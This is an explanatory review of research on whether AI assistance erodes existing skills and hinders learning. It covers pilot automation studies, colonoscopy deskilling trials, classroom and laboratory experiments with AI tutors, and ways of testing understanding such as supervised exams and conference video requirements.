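Skill loss can look like a productivity gain. Suppose a programmer needs 110 minutes for a task without AI and 100 with it, a saving of 9%. After a year of relying on AI, she needs 125 minutes without it and still 100 with it. An experiment would now find a saving of 20%, although she gets no more done than before. Skill loss could explain part of the apparent improvement between METR's two experiments, though newer tools are a more likely explanation. Ten programmers took part in both experiments and did some tasks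 without AI each time, but they chose different tasks, so a change in their unassisted times would be weak evidence of a change in skill.

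## Does working with AI erode skills that people already have?

Skills fade when people stop using them, and some fade much faster than others. Aviation researchers have studied this for decades because regulators need to know how long a pilot can go without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the dials and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing that something was wrong. Flying rules reflect this difference. Pilots may still fly by sight without passengers after almost two years away from flying, but they lose the right to fly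 on instruments after six months.

Automation can deprive airline pilots of practice at parts of their job. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a simulator, they flew with the automation on and with parts of it off. Their manual flying skills were mostly intact, though only two ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. Their manual flying was weakest when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two manual conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from 38% of their assigned speeds during this maneuver.

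In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks. The researchers took away the computer that follows the route, so pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. They also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail, in one case making every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. While navigating without the computer, pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. The researchers concluded that pilots may keep these skills only if they actively supervise the automation.

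The experiment did not measure skill loss directly, because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. None of the pilots had recently practiced with radio beacons, so some of their trouble may have come from unfamiliar equipment.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, predicted that AI could erode skills more than an autopilot does, because it takes over the kind of mental work that fades fastest. They added that experts might not notice the loss. For example, a surgeon whose AI-assisted operations keep going well has no reason to suspect that she has become worse at operating without AI. Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research that had tested this for AI assistants.

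### The Polish colonoscopy study

The first such evidence from medical practice came a year later, from colonoscopy. In this procedure, an endoscopist passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious growths on the screen. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

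*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. All had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The study compared 795 colonoscopies they performed in the three months before the centers introduced AI with 648 they performed without AI in the three months after.

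| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Once AI arrived, the date determined whether it was on or off for a given patient, so the last two rows of the table allow a reasonably fair comparison. But the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from comparing two periods, and nobody assigned patients or doctors to a period. It is therefore not a randomized result, even though the centers were taking part in a randomized trial. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later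 patients had been randomized.

In the last row, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced. Perhaps they had become so much less attentive that the AI made up only part of the loss. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower both of the later rates. The differences between the last row and each of the other two are small enough to be due to chance, so these data can't settle the question.

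### Other explanations for the fall

The biggest known change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022. This freed the centers to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that this could have affected the result. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon and did not know why 37% of patients were examined.

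The recorded differences between patients explain little of the fall in detection. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone would explain the six-point fall only if the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by about 29 percentage points, far more than the medians suggest.

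Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the overall result, because pooling all 19 doctors removes much of the noise in their individual detection rates. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. Each doctor in the study performed only about 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 afterward, so a ten-point shift in one doctor's rate would be unremarkable.

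But the fall was uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so a few individuals may account for much of the result. The rate also fell most at the center where it started highest, from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues noted that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain the larger fall there, but not the fall in the average across all four centers.

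The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. This decline was not statistically significant, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss, but that is because the estimate was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas found did stay the same, so any additional adenomas that doctors missed were probably less dangerous.

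If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The pilots in the 1971 experiment had not flown for four months, whereas the Polish doctors had used AI for three months at most and still performed almost half of their colonoscopies without it. It would be surprising if they had forgotten so quickly how to recognize an adenoma after decades of practice. They may instead have been looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI makes doctors less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Bhuta compares this to a driver who pays less attention in a car that can drive itself. A lapse in attention is as bad for the patient as lost skill, but doctors could probably correct it much faster.

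The researchers' confidence has varied. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They later replied to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study. In reply, they called their work hypothesis-generating and said trials were needed to determine whether the effect was real. The later description is more accurate. Sánchez similarly classes the finding as a "signal", his review's label for results from single studies or designs open to confounding.

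If the effect is real, it may also have inflated the benefit of AI measured in earlier trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI had made the doctors in those trials worse at unaided colonoscopy, some of that gain would come from a weaker comparison group. Zhou cautions that this is hard to judge without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

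### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

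| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Their rate afterward looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors performed the procedures. The experienced doctors' overall rate barely changed; three improved and three got worse.

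This weakens the case that AI causes lasting skill loss, but doesn't rule it out. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the easiest to miss. And the experienced doctors didn't find more polyps with AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were averse to using it, and some endoscopists find its sound signal disturbing.

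Pedersen and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Polish result mainly to timing. They tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if AI makes doctors less attentive only while they are using it regularly.

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a hospital installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so doctors switched between working with and without it, much as in Poland. The study lasted three years and covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the rest showed no significant change.

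Doctors could have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The study was also not randomized, and the patients examined without AI had more invasive cancers, 1.8% compared with 0.7%. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this to differences between the patients that their matching missed, and they urge caution about their finding of no deskilling.

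None of the three studies followed a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so none can fully separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. Together they make a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists unlikely, though a smaller or temporary loss remains plausible.

### Evidence from outside colonoscopy

Much of the research in other professions records opinions or habits instead of measuring skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, for example, is a survey of how lung specialists perceive the risk. In software engineering, Margondai and colleagues found only usage data from industry and programmers' own reports. The finding that customer support workers handled chats faster during outages is a partial exception.

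AI researchers have paid the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. The search may have missed relevant papers that used other words, but those conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. This supports the argument for a separate research area, because the people who build AI are not studying this question on their own.

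After the AI system AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional players began to study with programs stronger than any person, and their own moves got better. But they still have to play tournament games without help, so they keep practicing the skill themselves, while an endoscopist uses AI during the work itself. Go is therefore good evidence that experts can learn from AI, but weak evidence that they keep skills they hand over to it.

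Evidence on older technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that technology generally damages the mind, but it is weak evidence about deskilling, because a person can lose a professional skill without any cognitive impairment. People whose memory is failing may also stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern. A closer parallel is satellite navigation, which takes over a single skill. Habitual users had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years.

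Margondai and colleagues also suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because a language model can do the reasoning too. A calculator or a notebook takes over arithmetic or storage but leaves the reasoning to the person. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis with only limited support so far.

### When does losing a skill matter?

People have lost many skills to machines without much harm. One worry is that the machine will sometimes be unavailable. Let u be the share of procedures in which the AI is working, g the improvement in detection when it is, and d the loss of unaided skill. Average detection improves if

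u × g > (1 − u) × d.

Given the 8.1-point gain in the randomized trials and the 6.0-point loss in Poland, AI improves detection overall only if it is working in more than 43% of procedures. If it works in 99% of them, the lost skill lowers detection by an average of only 0.06 percentage points. But some hospitals see no gain from AI, so any loss of skill there is a net harm. Zhou reports that her hospital, at Stanford, tried AI for three months, found no significant improvement in detection and stopped using it.

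The average also doesn't show how serious a failure can be. If the AI stops working for an afternoon, a hospital can postpone routine colonoscopies, but a pilot in the air still has to land. Unaided skill is therefore most valuable where people have to act immediately and a mistake could kill someone.

Skill loss can do more damage when people have to catch the AI's mistakes, because then it matters even while the AI is working. Suppose an AI marks 80 of 100 adenomas, and a doctor who looks carefully would find 70 on her own. If their misses are independent, she finds 14 of the 20 that the AI overlooks, so together they find 94. If her own rate drops to 55%, she finds only 11, and the total falls to 91. With an AI that marks 98 of 100, the same decline would mean finding only 0.3 fewer adenomas, so this reason for keeping the skill weakens as AI improves.

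Some skills also support others. Few pilots will need to navigate by radio beacon, but a pilot who knows where the aircraft is can notice that someone has entered the wrong route into the computer. In colonoscopy, the AI can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to look behind every fold. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to exposing more of the colon and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The shift would be worthwhile if it happened, but the Polish study did not measure where doctors directed their attention. Doctors who wait for the AI to mark something might also search less thoroughly.

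Macnamara and colleagues add that clinicians will keep facing problems for which AI has no training data, such as a new virus with unfamiliar symptoms. They accept that people may not need to maintain a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task and new problems are rare. Measuring tumor volume might soon meet those conditions, but recognizing that a patient's illness fits no known pattern probably won't.

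### How aviation maintains skills

To preserve pilots' skills, many airlines let them turn off automation occasionally to practice, and crews are supposed to check the flight computer's calculations against rough ones of their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration has told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills and keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

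Accidents prompted some of the concern about skill loss. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The automation handed control to the crew after a sensor gave faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. Industry guidelines now recommend regular practice in manual flying.

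The 1971 experiment supports the idea that mental skills need more frequent practice. How much the practice helps is harder to judge. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco as a sign that the problem persists despite decades of reform. But crashes are too rare, and have too many causes, to be a good test of any training rule. In the simulator experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots who had practiced more recently did not fly significantly better by hand during arrival and approach, though with only 16 pilots the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The results also suggest that hand-flying may be the wrong skill to emphasize, since it held up fairly well without practice. Pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft and diagnosing failures, so airlines may get more from simulator sessions that remove the map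 or hide a faulty instrument.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to copy aviation by scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The trial in Poland already turned the AI off on some days, and the doctors' unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, time without it is not enough to keep doctors attentive, and they may also need feedback on their performance. Budzyń and Romańczyk recommend that endoscopists track their detection rates with and without AI separately, so that they notice a decline early. An individual doctor would need several hundred colonoscopies of each kind to distinguish a six-point fall from chance, so hospitals would have to pool results across doctors to detect it within a few months.

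## Does AI assistance stop people learning, and can design prevent it?

Learners have little skill to lose, so the question is whether AI reduces how much they learn. Researchers can test this in an hour by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants, taking it away and then testing everyone. The evidence on learners is therefore stronger than that on experienced endoscopists, which came from comparing two periods rather than randomly assigned groups.

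### Taking the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three alone. The control group did all 15 without help. Both groups saw the correct solution after a mistake, could skip any problem, and were paid the same however well they did.

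In the other two experiments, the researchers also gave the control group a sidebar, so that everyone lost one before the test. In a second fraction experiment, the control group's sidebar contained worked solutions that participants had already seen. In a reading comprehension experiment, it contained general test-taking tips.

The table shows how people did on the final three problems. The effect size, Cohen's d, is nearly the same measure as the Hedges' g that Vaccaro and colleagues used.

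| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Effect size (d) | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying. This excluded 3% of the AI group and 26% of the control group, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with a pretest that everyone took alone. This excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap between them shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance,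 though it was clear again in the reading experiment.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who didn't use it solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems were a poor measure of diligence, and diligent people may be less inclined to copy answers.

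Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. Instant answers may change their sense of how long a problem should take and make ordinary effort feel excessive. People who never struggle through a problem may also not find out that they can. The experiments tested neither explanation. Participants also gained nothing by persisting, whereas a student with an exam to pass might try harder.

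### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested people learning something they might need at work. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

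According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, an effect size of 0.74. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, although four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time and everyone with AI finished. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is good practice for finding mistakes in code that an AI wrote. Shen and Tamkin did this research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

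They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted the programmers by how they used the assistant.

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
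| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who kept asking the AI to fix their code made the most requests and took the longest, but learned the least. Those who asked about concepts worked nearly as fast as those who delegated everything and scored far higher. But their scores only matched those of the programmers without AI, and the only group that did much better had two people in it. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood the subject may have asked better questions.

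### Working alone before asking

A puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) separates how often people ask for help from how much they think before asking. The analysis covered 124 people who had to put six objects in order by following five rules. Everyone first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could get help, and then everyone worked alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle was worth one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one of the groups with help and 0.18 in the other.

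All three groups got faster. The group without help gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 and the group with cheap help 1.32. That order would fit with easy help hindering learning, but the difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. In the final phase, people who had had cheap help were as accurate as the rest but took longer, at 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group without help.

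Wu and colleagues then estimated how much skill each person gained. The share of time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted this gain, but the number of requests did not, once the researchers allowed for initial ability and independent effort. On this evidence, someone who thinks for two minutes and then asks for help three times should learn more than someone who asks once straight away. However, the researchers did not set how long people waited, and persistent people may both wait longer and learn more.

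People's scores while they had help also didn't reliably show what they could do alone. When the researchers used those scores to predict performance in the final phase, the predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who hadn't. A teacher who grades assisted homework could misjudge students in the same way.

### When ordinary ChatGPT helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. They gave 211 Middlebury College students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technology, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half were allowed to use ChatGPT. On a test immediately afterward, which everyone took without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still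 3.9 points ahead, though that difference was borderline statistically significant.

Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students with access to ChatGPT were more likely to admit breaking the rules on the first test, and the researchers estimate that this could account for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The results most likely differ because the AI replaced different parts of the students' work. In the fraction experiments, it did the task that the test measured. In the Middlebury experiment, the test measured knowledge of the technology, and students most often asked ChatGPT to explain it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Even so, graders also rated the essays they wrote without AI a week later slightly higher than the other group's, though the difference was again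 only borderline statistically significant.

Students who had ChatGPT write their first essay got much higher marks on it than the control group. A week later, when they wrote alone, they had no advantage. There were only seven of these students, so the result is tentative.

Time is another difference. Most of the Middlebury students used the full 35 minutes, whereas students at home can stop when the assignment is done. Let k be the proportion by which AI raises learning per minute and s the share of study time it saves. A student then learns more with AI only if

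(1 + k)(1 − s) > 1.

If AI explanations help a student learn 20% more per minute but she spends 30% less time studying, she learns 16% less overall. If she studies for as long as before, she learns 20% more.

Research outside the laboratory suggests that lost study time is a real problem. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Strömberg and colleagues with Chinese secondary students, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as those without it scored the same. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of records from the learning platform ALEKS, links generative AI to students spending less time on math problems and learning less from them. The study was observational, and four of the researchers work for the platform's owner.

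### What short experiments can miss

An hour-long experiment is too short to show lasting harm. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, and someone who has missed 12 practice problems can make them up in an afternoon. The damage would be serious if students copied answers every week and never caught up, but measuring that would take an experiment lasting at least a school term, and even the Middlebury experiment followed up with its students after only a week.

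The sudden removal of the AI may also have lowered people's scores by annoying them or making them less willing to work hard for the last few minutes. The control group's sidebar was meant to account for this, but losing solutions they had already seen is very different from losing an AI that answers everything.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) used a similar fraction task but told participants in advance that they would take the test without AI. Those who had practiced with AI solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who had practiced without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning may have removed most of the harm, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the six points that Liu and colleagues found. The assistant may also have contributed to the result, because it gave full answers only to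 participants who explicitly asked for them, and fewer than 40% ever did. Researchers could test whether the warning matters by giving all participants the same assistant and warning only half of them.

People might also change how they study once they notice what AI does to their learning, but the evidence that they notice is mixed. At Middlebury, students who had not been allowed ChatGPT thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points. Those who had been allowed it estimated 3.0, close to the actual 3.9, so experience seems to have made them more realistic. But Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in Turkish schools where students who had used an unrestricted chatbot did not notice that they had learned less.

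### Tutors that withhold answers

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) is the best-known test of whether design can prevent AI assistance from harming learning. The experiment randomly assigned classes with a total of 839 high school students to practice math with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of direct answers, or without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below those who had practiced without AI, although they had solved more problems during practice. Students who had used the hint version scored 0.01 standard deviations below the no-AI group, according to the summary by Contractor and Reyes.

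The guarded tutor therefore avoided the harm but did not improve on learning without AI, a distinction that *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) also makes. Such a tutor may still be useful, because students will use AI whether or not their school provides it, and a harmless tutor is better than a chatbot that impairs learning. But students can still open an ordinary chatbot at home, so the safeguard protects them only while they use the guarded tutor.

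Withholding answers is one of several ways to steer learners toward doing their own thinking. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers gave learners the same AI with and without such steering. Steering raised unaided scores in four, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The largest gain was in a study by Hou and colleagues, where engineering students who followed a structured series of prompts did far better than those who used the AI as they liked. In the other two experiments, steering made no clear difference. Students in Nottingham who received written advice on using ChatGPT to learn Esperanto pasted in fewer questions but didn't score any higher.

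Delaying help has had a disappointing result so far, despite the evidence from the puzzles. Fischer and colleagues gave economics students in Berlin an AI tutor based on their textbook, either from the start or after ten minutes of reading alone. On an unaided exam, students with immediate access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who had only the textbook. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A tutor that explains a text may be most useful when the student first gets confused, whereas the puzzle button gave away part of the solution.

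### Showing learners what they handed over

Maier and colleagues left the AI unrestricted and tried to change how people used it. After each of ten practice problems, some of their 704 British participants saw a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problem. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it prompts people to think about their own thinking. Other participants earned ten points for each correct answer, but only one if they had asked for the full solution. Another group got both the messages and the points.

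| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback averaged about 65% on the test, similar to participants who had practiced without AI. The two AI groups without feedback averaged 60%. The benefit of adding feedback is uncertain. It was statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test for improvement, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A good part of the difference also comes from the low score of the group with only a reward.

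About 38% of people who got feedback asked the AI for a full answer at least once, almost the same share as with AI alone. But feedback seems to have made them less likely to ask again. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without.

The reward may not have helped because it reduced use of the assistant overall. Asking for guidance carried no penalty, but people in the reward group still seem to have asked for less of it, and they found the work harder. Students at a school that simply discourages AI could also give up useful explanations along with the answers.

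### AI tutors compared with ordinary teaching

The most encouraging results come from trials in real courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses in subjects such as statistics and forecasting. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, and others had students interview simulated customers or managers. The study, which covered 7,200 students, randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and compared scores on exams taken without AI. Bastani and a colleague from the Turkish trial were among the researchers.

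In Sierra Leone, the team behind Google's LearnLM models had 48 math classes either use a guided version of Gemini in half their weekly lessons or continue as usual. In Britain, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor called Medly with students' usual revision for GCSE science exams, taken at about 16. At the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and colleagues gave beginning programmers a tutor that guided them through an exercise. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam.

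The table gives score differences in standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| AI tutoring | Compared with | Difference in score | Better than learning without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' own tools, 19 universities | Classes that adopted them later | +0.26 to +0.32 | Yes |
| Guided Gemini, Sierra Leone | Standard math lessons | +0.26 | Yes |
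| Medly, GCSE science | Usual revision | +0.33 | Probably |
| Guided programming tutor, Munich | No AI | −0.07 | No |
| AI tutors for the GRE | Human tutors | Equivalent | Not tested by this comparison |

The university trial covered the widest range of courses and lasted whole terms, but it can't show which tools worked. The instructors also had technical support and a reason to rethink their teaching, so some of the gain may have come from the attention they gave their courses. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial shows that a course with well-planned AI beats the same course without that planning. That comparison is more useful to a university than one with students who never use AI.

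The Medly result is less certain because 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the second. More students dropped out of the comparison group than out of the group with the tutor. If the students who left differed from those who stayed, the estimate could be too high or too low.

In Munich, both the tutor and ordinary ChatGPT improved students' work on the exercise but not their knowledge afterward. A university that looked only at the completed exercises would have concluded that both had helped students learn.

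Some trials compare AI with good teaching, which is a harder test. Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class, at least when tested immediately. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools in which human tutors checked an AI's messages before sending them, and approved the vast majority without changes. The trial did not measure longer-term learning.

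Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomized trials that compared the unaided test scores of students who had studied with and without AI. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The average excludes the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin, because their participants were not students. It includes studies as different as the Turkish trial and small trials of medical and dental students, which found gains of up to 0.67 standard deviations. It may also be too high if researchers are more likely to publish successes. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that AI generally stops students from learning, but not to predict how a particular tutor will affect a school's students.

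AI seems most likely to improve learning when it gives students something they would otherwise lack. A student in a large class may get little individual feedback, so a tutor that marks her practice problems at midnight helps her learn more. If the tutor does the problems for her, she learns less than she would without it. Guardrails can prevent that, but they don't guarantee that the tutor will improve her learning.

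### Testing what people understand

If assisted work no longer shows what people know, institutions need another way to find out. The simplest is a supervised exam without AI, which Li and colleagues used. Supervision matters because, in an early trial run by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did with stricter warnings. The researchers had to move to another recruitment service and record participants' screens.

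Exams don't suit work that takes months, such as writing a research paper. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, therefore asks authors to show in another way that they understand what they submit. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but every submission needs a video in which one of them explains the work.

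Nobody has yet measured whether this makes authors understand their papers better. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. The new rules didn't prevent that increase, though it might have been larger without them. A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can read out an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with a question.

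A live conversation is harder to fake. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which interviewing students about their own code helped them learn, perhaps because expecting questions gave them a reason to understand their work. But expecting a test is not always enough. Anthropic told the programmers in its experiment that a quiz would follow, and eight of them still ended up letting the AI write all their code. They had limited time, a fixed fee, and no penalty for a bad score.
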